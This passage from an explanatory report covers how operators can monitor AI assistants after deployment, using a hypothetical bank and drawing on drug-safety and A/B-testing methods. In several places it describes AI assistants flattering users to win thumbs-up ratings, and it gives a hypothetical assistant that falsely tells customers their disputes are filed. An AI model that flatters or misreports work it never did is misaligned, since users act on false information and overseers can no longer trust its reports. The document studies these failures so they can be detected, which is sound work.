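2. **Some harm comes later or out of the user's sight.** A late fee takes a day to appear, and a false belief may never come to light.
3. **Operators decide by averages.** Suppose an update raises the share of thumbs-up by one point among 98% of users. Among the other 2%, whom it harms by telling them what they want to hear, the share rises by ten points. The average goes up by 1.18 points, and the harmed users account for 0.2 of that. They make the update look better.
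4. **Optimising for ratings favours whatever raises them, useful or not.**

The first two premises show only that ratings are incomplete. An operator could allow for the resulting error if it stayed the same from one version to the next, but the fourth premise explains why it can grow.

Suppose a version's rating is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery, which vary independently across candidate versions and follow bell curves. If the operator picks the version with the highest rating, the share of its lead that comes from usefulness is on average:

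share from usefulness = variance of usefulness ÷ (variance of usefulness + variance of flattery)

If usefulness and flattery vary equally among candidate versions, half of the winner's lead in ratings comes from usefulness. As a product matures, its candidate versions tend to become similar in usefulness. If the standard deviation of flattery is then twice that of usefulness, only a fifth of the lead comes from usefulness (1 ÷ (1 + 4)). The operator could follow the same procedure for years and see similar gains in ratings, but get less value from each one.

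The fourth premise has limits, because flattery doesn't always make a system more popular. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the two sycophantic versions were no more popular than the default, which was already quite agreeable. The public reaction to HH also suggests that many people dislike flattery once they recognise it. The danger is greatest when users enjoy flattery without recognising it.

### Respecting what users want

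Defenders of ratings and engagement can argue that these measures usually track value, because people give a thumbs-down when something has gone wrong and tend to abandon tools that don't help them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Even when approval and accuracy diverged, harm didn't always follow. In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people revised emails using one of the four versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

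The reply also has a moral side, because an operator that ignores what adults say they like replaces their idea of what is good for them with its own. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled models, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what ChatGPT users write about sycophancy, found that some valued it as emotional support, while others blamed it for isolating people from their friends. Sharma and colleagues also accept that the high ratings in their data could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

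This reply is persuasive about tone, since the bank has no good reason to give a cold assistant to a customer who wants a warm one. It is much weaker about facts that the customer can't see. If the assistant falsely says "your dispute is filed", a customer who gives it a thumbs-up hasn't chosen to leave the dispute unfiled. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as objective or honest, so many of them had not knowingly chosen flattery over a frank opinion. Telling users what happened doesn't override their preferences, because they need that information to form them.

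Heavy use is also weak evidence of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

A workable compromise is to let users choose the style but not the accuracy. OpenAI did part of this in 2025, when it let users pick personalities such as "candid" or "friendly" after some complained that GPT-5, which was less validating, felt cold. The bank could offer a similar choice and run its deadline and pressure tests on every style, so that a friendly style that gives in to the customer would fail.

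### Training on the monitoring signal

OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal, which made them less reliable for checking the resulting model. Its A/B tests measured thumbs ratings and which answers users preferred. A model trained to win approval would probably do well on both, whether it had become more useful or more flattering, so the favourable A/B results were weaker evidence for launching than they seemed.

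Training on a rating can make it much weaker evidence of quality, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the bank's thumbs-up rate rises after 80% of good updates and 30% of bad ones. If an update is equally likely to be good or bad, a rise lifts the probability that it is good from 50% to 73% (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.30)). The bank then starts training its assistant on thumbs ratings, and the rate rises after 95% of good updates and 90% of bad ones. Now a rise lifts the probability to only 51%. A failure to rise would still be informative, cutting the probability to 33% (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10)). Once a rating is part of training, the bank should expect good results on it and treat bad results as a warning.

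Holding some users' ratings out of the training data guards against over-optimisation for particular raters, but it doesn't solve the problem of flattery. If most people enjoy being flattered, the held-out users will too. The bank needs to hold out a different kind of evidence, such as whether the assistant filed the disputes it promised to file.

Any measure used to shape a system also becomes less reliable as a check on that system. When Williams and colleagues used an LLM judge to filter training data, the model learned behaviour that the judge did not filter out, so they could no longer rely on that judge to evaluate the result. Meta's version 12 scored well on a reward model used in its training and then lost engagement. If OpenAI trains on long-term satisfaction, as it proposed, it will need another way to check whether users are better off in the long term.

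Goodhart's law also applies when a measure becomes a target for staff, even if it isn't used in training. The Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That target made a rise in usage weaker evidence that the product had improved.

The bank should therefore list every measure it uses to train the assistant, choose between versions or reward its staff. For each serious harm, it should also have at least one guardrail metric that isn't on that list. For the overdraft deadline, someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the assistant's ratings could compare 200 randomly chosen answers with the fee schedule each month.

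## Detecting harms that are rare or slow to appear

If someone checks 200 randomly chosen answers against the fee schedule each month, the bank will soon notice an error that affects one answer in twenty. The same check would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one conversation in 10,000, even though that harm would occur about 100 times a week in a service with a million weekly conversations. Averages would barely change even if an update doubled the harm's rate. The share of harmless conversations would fall from 99.99% to 99.98%, and many dashboards would show both figures as 100%. Other harms are common but take months to appear, by which time the operator may have released several new versions.

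### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the bank worries that its assistant responds badly when customers in debt mention suicide. Reviewers read a random sample of n conversations and find no such case. The rule of three says that the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking how high the rate, p, could be and still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing:

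(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers find no cases of a harm in a random sample of 3,000 conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 0.1%. For a service with a million conversations a week, that rate would mean 1,000 cases a week. To lower the limit to 10 cases a week, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 conversations without finding one.

The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only 60%, the limit after finding no cases in 3,000 conversations is about 1,700 cases a week.

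Reviewers find cases much faster when they search where the harm is likely. Suppose a simple filter selects 10,000 of the week's million conversations because they mention despair or self-harm. Reviewers read 500 of these and find 20 bad responses, or 4%, which implies about 400 among the 10,000. They also read 3,000 of the 990,000 conversations the filter didn't select and find none. By the rule of three, those 990,000 could contain up to 990 more. The bank has 20 real failures to learn from, but its estimate of the total ranges from about 400 to 1,400, mostly because of uncertainty about the conversations the filter didn't select.

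### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of this kind for a very large service. The company published them in October 2025 and described them as an initial analysis:

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
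| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the first figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get about 560,000 people. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for suicidal planning. OpenAI counted possible signs of illness, whatever the user had asked for, so Windows Central went too far in describing the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, since any group of 800 million people will include many in crisis.

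To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of the signs, had outside experts review them, and looked for the signs in live traffic. It doesn't give the detection system's error rates, which can greatly change the estimate for something this rare. Suppose the system flags 0.07% of users and catches 80% of real cases. The true share would be about 0.075% (600,000 people) if the system wrongly flags one in 10,000 unaffected users, but only 0.025% (200,000 people) if it wrongly flags five in 10,000. Clinicians would have to check tens of thousands of unaffected users to tell those two error rates apart.

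OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable. An operator that changes its definitions should apply both the old and new ones to the same week's conversations to tell a change in users from a change in measurement.

Because real cases are rare, OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic, selected as likely to produce bad responses. On the mental health test, the share of responses that broke its guidelines fell from 73% with the previous GPT-5 model to 8% with the new one, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI estimated the reduction in live traffic at 65%. For suicide and self-harm, the reductions were closer, at 61% on the test and 65% in live traffic. As with other benchmarks, a gain on the test did not always carry over in full to real use. The standard for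 judging responses is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### How drug-safety agencies find signals

Medicines regulators have long looked for rare harms in voluntary reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes how software regularly, often monthly, compares the number of reports for each combination of a drug and a medical event with the number expected if the two were unrelated. A combination that exceeds set thresholds becomes a "signal of disproportionate reporting", and staff decide whether to read the individual reports and look for other data.

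A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). An AI company could use it to compare two versions of a chatbot:

| | Reports that mention self-harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 36 | b = 1,164 | 1,200 |
| Old version | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and here it is about 29. Another common rule requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 1. The interval here is 2.0 to 4.5, so the new version easily meets both sets of criteria.

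A PRR of 3 means that self-harm makes up three times as large a share of the reports. It doesn't mean that the new version is three times as dangerous. The ratio depends on what people choose to report, as these variations on the example show:

| What happens | Self-harm reports, new version | All reports, new version | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 36 | 1,200 | 3.0 |
| Users of the new version send half as many reports of every kind | 18 | 600 | 3.0 |
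| A news story had tripled the self-harm reports, and the company removes the extra ones | 12 | 1,176 | 1.0 |
| A billing fault adds 2,400 reports | 36 | 3,600 | 1.0 |

Under-reporting therefore leaves the ratio unchanged if it affects all kinds of report equally. However, it makes the counts useless for estimating how many people were harmed, and it can keep a rare harm below the minimum of three reports. Publicity can create a signal even when the product hasn't changed, an effect Cutroneo and colleagues call notoriety bias. An investigator can check for this by plotting the ratio weekly to see whether it rose before or after the publicity. A flood of unrelated complaints can also hide a real signal, which recalculating the ratio without them may reveal.

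Regulators normally use the method to compare one drug with all the others in a database. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using it to compare the safety of two drugs, partly because the reports don't show how many people took each one. An AI company, however, knows how many conversations each version has handled. If the new version has handled 2 million and the old one 5 million, self-harm reports number 18 per million conversations on the new version and 12 on the old, a ratio of only 1.5. The PRR is twice that because users of the new version send half as many reports of all kinds per conversation, perhaps because it has fewer everyday faults. The company should calculate both ratios, though neither corrects for publicity.

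### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

It can take a long time to settle whether a signal reflects a real risk. In July 2023, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and obesity medicines that includes Wegovy. In its first update, the FDA (2024) said the reports often contained too little information to demonstrate a clear link. Clinical trials had found no link, but they included so few cases that the agency couldn't rule out a small risk.

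Later that year, *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found a disproportionate number of reports of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy. The signal disappeared when the researchers left out reports on patients also taking antidepressants. They suggested that people with existing psychiatric problems might be more vulnerable to the drug, but such people also have a higher risk of suicidal thoughts without it.

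By January 2026 the FDA (2026) had pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients, and had used insurance records to compare about 1.2 million new users of GLP-1 drugs with about 1.1 million new users of another diabetes medicine. Neither analysis found an increased risk, and the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warning from three products. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, a study of European reports, suggests that safety alerts may have prompted some of the reports.

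The reports were a good reason to investigate, even though the result was reassuring. Many other signals are never confirmed or ruled out. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, found no later study that confirmed any of 56 suspected drug reactions that researchers had identified with this kind of analysis. Hardly anyone had checked, so the lack of confirmation doesn't show that they were false alarms.

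An AI company can investigate by reading the reported conversations, removing duplicate reports and then running an A/B test of the two versions. But measuring a change in a rare harm takes a very large experiment. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 12 to 18 reports per million conversations, the company would need about 6.5 million conversations with each version. If the possible harm is self-harm, keeping the suspect version running that long may not be acceptable.

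### Predicting slow harms with a surrogate index

When a harm takes months or years to appear, an operator can try to predict the long-term outcome from early signs. A surrogate is a short-term outcome that stands in for a later one, as tumour size does for survival in cancer trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction using two datasets. The first is historical and contains both the surrogates and the long-term outcome. The second comes from a new experiment that has so far produced only the surrogates.

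surrogate index = average long-term outcome of past users with the same surrogates and background

predicted long-term effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

In the simplest version, each surrogate has a fixed weight. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a new assistant will make customers close their accounts within a year. Its records show that, among similar customers, those who make a repeat contact in the first month are 4 percentage points more likely to close their accounts, and those who make a formal complaint are a further 10 points more likely. In a one-month A/B test, the new assistant raises the share of customers who make a repeat contact by 2 points and the share who complain by 0.5 points. The predicted rise in closures is 0.02 × 4 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.13 percentage points, or 1,300 accounts for every million customers.

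The prediction depends on three assumptions. First, the experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. Second, the choice of assistant must affect the outcome only through the surrogates, so that once the bank knows a customer's surrogates and background, knowing which assistant the customer used would not improve the prediction. This is called surrogacy. Third, the link between the surrogates and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the old data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The bank can't test the last two assumptions with the data it has when it makes the prediction.

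A new kind of system can easily break both. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks to predict purchases. If its past adverts were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. If the new advert is clickbait, clicks rise but purchases don't. An AI assistant could make the bank's surrogates misleading in the same way. If the new version is better at calming people down, fewer customers will complain in the first month, and the index will predict fewer closures. But if it calms them by promising to file disputes and never filing them, they may leave later in greater numbers, which the index would miss because the old data contain no customers who were calm for that reason.

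The method can work well when the new treatment resembles the old ones. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California, using data from three other places to predict the programme's effect in Riverside. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement.

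*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared the surrogate index's predictions with actual results in nine long trials in developing countries. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which the paper attributes partly to missing surrogates. If the same happens with harmful effects, slow harms will look smaller than they are.

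*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from tests at Netflix to predict results at 63 days. The predictions led to the same launch decision as the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but they identified only 65% of the versions that should have launched based on the 63-day results. These figures imply that only about one version in ten should have launched, so rejecting every version would have been right about 90% of the time. More reassuringly, the predictions never supported launching a version whose 63-day result was significantly negative. However, all the tests were of personalisation algorithms, and two months is too short to reveal many harms.

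### Long-running holdout groups

Operators can also wait and measure slow effects instead of predicting them. In a holdout, they keep a small random group of users on the old version, or without the feature, for months or years after everyone else has changed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 15 online platforms and concluded that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

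Their participants agreed that effects rarely change direction over time, but several of the exceptions involved content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality rules, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more content views, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the holdout group. Tests that ended after one month at Facebook or three weeks at YouTube would have favoured the wrong choice.

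Sigerson and colleagues also found that platforms trust a surrogate only for the kind of change they have tested it on. One participant said that a link between activity at seven days and activity at 60 days might fail if a team sent users a notification every seven days. Even a few long experiments can show whether a surrogate still works.

A holdout must be large enough to detect small increases in harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in yearly account closures from 5% to 5.5%, the bank would need about 16,000 customers in its holdout, assuming far more customers use the new assistant. The bank must also count every customer in their originally assigned group, including those who stop using the assistant, because the people the assistant harmed may be the first to leave.

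Most of the platforms' evidence concerns activity and revenue, so it is of little use for judging effects on health or wellbeing. A chatbot company that worries about loneliness has to survey both groups about it. Holdouts also get harder to interpret as the product changes, because after a year the comparison measures the combined effect of every update since the start. And if early results suggest that one version is dangerous, the operator can't justify leaving people on it to finish collecting data.

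### When treatment makes a correct alert look wrong

Some outcomes stay misleading however long the operator waits, because the system's own decisions change them. *AI Monitoring*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will soon return to hospital. The model scored well on a standard measure of how accurately it ranked patients by risk, but most of its high-risk flags were wrong. The article warns that staff soon learn to ignore such alerts.

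A second possible reason why few flagged patients return is that the alert worked. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without extra help. Staff give all 100 extra care, which prevents half of those returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the alerts seem to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If better care prevented 30 returns, the alerts would seem to be right only 10% of the time. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the model would rate such patients as low risk and might stop flagging the people who most need help.

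The hospital can avoid this problem by recording the model's predictions before launch without showing them to staff. If it has enough staff to help only half of the flagged patients, it can also choose at random who gets the extra care. In the example, about 20 of the 50 patients without extra care would return, so the alerts are right about 40% of the time. About 10 of the 50 patients with extra care would return, so the care roughly halves the risk. A bank that blocks accounts after fraud alerts has the same problem, because blocking an account can prevent the fraud that the alert correctly predicted.

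### When rejection hides the outcome

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose a bank's model approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 3% of the borrowers default. The model looks good, but the bank has no repayment records for the other 3,000 applicants. The default rate would be 3% even if most of them would have repaid. Retraining the model on borrowers alone doesn't help, because that data leaves out the applicants it may have wrongly rejected.

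To find out, the bank can make small loans to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise have narrowly refused. Suppose it refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 8%, and it lends to 100 of the 1,000 people just over that cutoff. If six default, the model may be too strict. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%, so the bank would need several hundred such loans to be reasonably sure. The experiment costs money and could leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay, which is a reason to keep the loans small and limit them to applicants close to the cutoff.

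Repayment records from other lenders are a cheaper source of evidence, but they cover only the refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, and those applicants may be more likely to repay than the rest. Outcomes are hidden in a similar way when an assistant refuses refunds or declines to answer medical questions.

### What hospitals now monitor

Hospitals have started to look beyond the accuracy of their models. IHI brought together leaders from several health organisations, who recommend monitoring three things:

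- **Statistical performance:** how well the model predicts, including how often its alerts are right.
- **Patient outcomes:** whether readmissions or deaths fall, and whether gaps between groups of patients narrow.
- **Use by clinicians:** whether staff see the alerts, act on them or work around them.

The third, a record of who received the extra care, makes the other two easier to interpret. If readmissions don't fall, it helps the hospital tell whether the care failed or staff never gave it. It also helps show whether a patient who stayed well was a false alarm or a success. The hospital still needs a comparison group, since readmissions may fall because of a new drug or a mild winter.

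Linking predictions to later outcomes takes a lot of staff time, and IHI says most health systems lack the people and money to do it comprehensively. Most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and many are starting to sort their AI tools by risk so that those affecting the treatment of very ill patients get the closest attention. Good practice is still developing for generative AI, which writes text instead of predicting a number, according to the article.

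## Combining the signals into one judgement

A hospital that tracks its model's accuracy, its patients' outcomes and its staff's use of alerts has to decide what to do when the three disagree. A bank has the same problem if its AI assistant's ratings and repeat contacts have both risen but the test score hasn't changed. The bank can combine the figures into one score, pursue a target within limits set by guardrail metrics, or ask a reviewer to read the figures side by side.

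### One weighted score

People who run online experiments call a single measure of success an overall evaluation criterion. Kohavi and colleagues define it as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective. Experimenters must be able to measure it within the experiment and must believe that it drives long-term success. Bing's combination of revenue, sessions per user and other measures is one example. The simplest way to combine measures is to multiply the change in each by a weight and add the results.

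Suppose the bank gives a weight of 0.5 to cost savings, 0.3 to satisfaction and 0.2 to safety, which it measures as the share of conversations without a harmful answer. A new version raises savings by 4% and satisfaction by 1%, while the safe share falls from 99.9% to 99.8%:

score = 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 2.28

Harmful answers have doubled, from 1,000 to 2,000 per million conversations, but this lowered the version's score by only 0.02 points, so it still looks like a clear success. The bank would have to raise the weight on safety from 0.2 to 23 to bring the score down to zero.

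The result also depends on the units. If the bank counts harmful answers instead of safe conversations, the same change is a 100% rise, which takes 20 points off the score and brings it down to −17.7. Even then, a 40% rise in savings would cancel out a doubling of harmful answers. Every weighted score contains an exchange rate like this between its metrics, even if nobody has calculated it.

A weighted score is still the better choice when the bank would accept a trade-off, such as slightly slower answers for slightly more accurate ones. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?* quotes Ron Kohavi and co-authors' argument that a single metric settles trade-offs once for many experiments. A team then can't pick whichever figure went up after seeing the results. A combined score can also detect small gains spread over several noisy measures. If five independent measures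 each improve by one standard error, none of the changes is significant on its own, but their average is 2.2 standard errors above zero.

Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) say in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* that choosing the weights often takes several iterations. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) add in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that a large company's business may be too varied for one score, and that staff may not understand a complicated score.

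The same choice comes up inside a single test. Anthropic describes some tasks that an agent passes if its combined score is high enough and others on which it must satisfy every grader, as well as hybrids of the two. Its guide recommends partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps a team track progress, but the bank shouldn't let a polite tone make up for a skipped identity check.

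### A target with guardrails

Schultzberg and colleagues work at the music-streaming company Spotify, which releases a change only if it meets four conditions:

1. At least one success metric has improved significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric is significantly better than its limit.
3. No success, guardrail or other monitored metric has become significantly worse.
4. No check on the experiment itself has failed, such as a check that the two groups have the expected sizes.

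A team trying to increase the time people spend on music might use podcast listening as a guardrail and monitor crashes under the third condition.

The drawback is that a good change has to pass every test. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, all ten will clear it less than 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by dividing the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting a good change among the tests. With ten guardrails and one target, each test needs a 98.2% chance of passing a good change instead of 80%, which takes a little over twice as many users. The guardrails don't need a stricter significance level, because each extra one gives a bad change another chance to fail. Since adding guardrails increases the number of users needed, the bank should reserve them for losses it won't accept in exchange for gains elsewhere.

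### Reading the signals side by side

A reviewer can use disagreements between signals that a weighted score would average away. If ratings improve and later outcomes get worse by the same amount, an equally weighted score is zero, just as it would be in a week when nothing happened. These are common patterns at the bank:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests steady, complaints up | A fault on some servers or devices; a new kind of question; news coverage | Compare complaint rates by version, server and date, then run the test questions where the rate is highest |
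| Ratings up, later outcomes worse | Flattery; confident wrong answers; a new button layout | Follow up a random sample of highly rated chats and see what happened to the customers |
| Tests down, users content | An outdated answer key; a changed judge; errors that customers can't see yet | Read the failed answers beside the current rules |
| Retention down, all else steady | Prices, competitors or the season; a slow harm | Compare with the holdout group |
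| Nothing moves after a large change | Too few customers; the change never reached them | Look at the confidence interval and confirm which version is live |
| A sudden large improvement | Double counting; lost or extra records | Compare the figure with a second set of records |
| An early gain that fades | Novelty | Plot the effect by each customer's first, second and later visits |
| Average steady, one group worse | A fault in one language, app version or product | Test that group separately on new data |

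*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes Microsoft experiments that show why these checks are necessary. In one, page views on the MSN website rose by 0.5%, enough to matter for a business like MSN. The rise was not statistically significant, but the experiment was unlikely to detect a change that small, since it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change was 7.8% or more.

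In another experiment, a new way of delivering notifications to Skype's iPhone app reduced how many records the app lost, which made it look as if the number of calls that connected had changed. Figures from the servers were still valid. The bank should likewise check what the assistant says about a refund against the payment system.

A short-lived response to something new can also be mistaken for a lasting improvement. Microsoft's Edge browser showed some people a prompt to add a favourite site, and clicks on favourite sites rose by 2.07%. Dmitriev and colleagues found no significant effect on later visits when they analysed them separately from the visit with the prompt.

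Splitting customers into groups can mislead if the change affects who belongs to each group. In a Bing experiment, sessions per user rose both among people who saw a certain kind of extra link and among those who didn't, but not across all users. The new version showed the links to fewer people. Those who no longer saw them were less active than people who still did but more active than people who never had, so moving them from one group to the other raised both averages. The bank should therefore group customers by something it knew before the change, such as their type of account.

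Unusually good results need checking too. When Bing tried longer advert headlines in 2012, revenue rose so fast that an automatic alert went off within hours. Jumps like this usually come from a bug, such as billing advertisers twice, but repeated experiments confirmed that this one was real and increased revenue by 12%.

Relying on a reviewer is risky because almost any bad figure has an innocent explanation, and someone who wants to launch will find it. Schultzberg and colleagues say that the reasoning behind release decisions is seldom transparent and often varies between teams. The bank can limit these problems by writing down, before each release, which patterns would stop it. It could then use guardrails for serious harms, a weighted score to choose among the versions that pass them, and a reviewer when the signals disagree.

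### Whether the assistant or the judge has changed

A fall in an LLM judge's scores may mean that the assistant has got worse or that the judge has become stricter, perhaps because its supplier updated the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell the difference. The operator keeps a fixed set of items that people have already labelled, and the current judge regularly scores some of them again. Changes to the assistant can't affect those scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed.

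In one experiment, Li replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient model. With 200 labelled items and one rescored for every five live items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 labelled items and one rescored for every twenty live items, it detected the change in only four.

A stricter judge is harder to identify because it lowers the live scores too and may set off the main alarm first. Li's method therefore waits before attributing a drop to the assistant. With a wait of 300 live items, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another.

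In half of those runs, however, the assistant had also got worse. In such cases the method reports a problem only with the judge, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the assistant. The bank still has to check the assistant after replacing or recalibrating the judge. It also has to relabel the fixed items when its own rules change.

### How many false alarms to expect

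Suppose the bank tests 40 independent measures every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. When nothing is wrong, it should expect two false alarms a day (40 × 0.05), or about 730 a year. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If there is one real fault a month and each sets off three alarms, about one alarm in 21 is real.

Related measures, such as complaints and refunds, tend to raise false alarms on the same days. The bank still averages two false alarms a day, but it has more quiet days and more days with several alarms at once, which staff can easily mistake for strong evidence. Dividing the 5% by 40 would give each measure a daily false-alarm rate of 0.125% and the bank about 18 false alarms a year. But with a limit that strict, the bank would also miss many small faults.

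### Tests that allow repeated looks

A related problem is that false alarms become more likely when the bank repeatedly tests the same data as it accumulates. If the bank checks an A/B test ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. When Li applied an ordinary test to the judge's scores after every new observation, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. The bank still has to check results during the test, because it may need to stop a harmful version early.

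Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix were repeating tests designed to be run only once. The company therefore adopted sequential tests, which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how often the results are checked.

One way to build such a test is as a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose 2% of the bank's conversations are normally faulty, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 5%. It starts with an imaginary stake of $1, and reviewers check a random sample of conversations. Each faulty conversation multiplies the stake by 2.5 (0.05 ÷ 0.02), and each sound one multiplies it by about 0.97 (0.95 ÷ 0.98).

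If the fault rate is still 2%, these bets break even on average. The stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the bank can check after every conversation and raise an alarm at $20. Four faults in the first 20 conversations would bring the stake to about $24. If the rate has risen to 5%, the alarm typically comes after around 200 conversations.

However, the stake shrinks while conversations are normal. After 1,000 of them, it would typically be well below a cent, and a new fault would take far longer to detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, an October 2026 paper, notes that such bets can be used to build a cumulative-sum chart. In the bank's version, the stake would return to $1 whenever it fell below that. These restarts make false alarms more likely, so the bank would need a limit higher than $20.

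Lindon and colleagues also argue that comparing averages is not enough. Suppose every customer waits two seconds for an answer. After an update, 99% wait 1.5 seconds and 1% wait 51.5 seconds. The average is still two seconds, but one customer in a hundred will think the assistant has broken. Netflix's method therefore compares the whole range of values in the two versions.

### Cumulative-sum charts

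A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small changes that last. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The bank could use one for daily complaints about wrong information:

today's sum = yesterday's sum + today's complaints − normal level − allowance

If the result is negative, the sum restarts at zero. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. Suppose the bank normally gets 40 such complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 6. It sets the allowance at 3 and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 30:

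| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 38 | 45 | 41 | 47 | 50 | 46 | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 22 | 27 | 33 |

The alarm triggers on day 9. A rule that triggers only when a single day reaches 58 complaints, three standard deviations above normal, would not have triggered by then.

JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a page of software documentation, recommends judging a chart by its average run length, the number of observations it takes on average to give a signal. If complaints follow a bell curve and the days are independent, the two rules compare as follows:

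| | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a lasting rise of 6 complaints a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative-sum chart | About 940 days | About 10 days |
| Single-day limit | About 740 days | About 44 days |

With 40 independent charts like this, the bank would get a false alarm about every 23 days instead of two a day. But real complaints bunch up around paydays, and Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier answers, so conversations are not independent. The bank should therefore run the chart on a year of old data and count the alarms.

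The settings may not carry over to a new model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a cumulative-sum rule developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models. The rule detected 6 of 18 conversations with deliberately introduced drift on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. The paper also found that performance could start to decline at the first turn of a conversation, leaving no normal period for comparison. Similarly, if the bank sets its normal level in the week after a faulty update, the chart will treat the fault as normal.

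### Setting a threshold by its costs

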